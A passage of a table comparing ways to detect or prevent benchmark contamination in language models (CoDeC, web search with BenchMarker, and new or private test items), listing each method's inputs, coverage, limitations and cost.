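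| CoDeC (Zawalski and colleagues) | The model's token probabilities | Familiarity with a whole dataset, including reworded versions | Cannot separate test items from related text | Two passes through the model per sample |
| Web search (*BenchMarker*) | A search service and a language model as judge | Questions published online | Misses many online copies and cannot show that a model trained on them | One search and one judgement per question |
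| New or private items | None to the training data | Prevents memorisation of the items instead of detecting it | Items may resemble older ones, leak later or contain mistakes | Continued writing and checking by experts |
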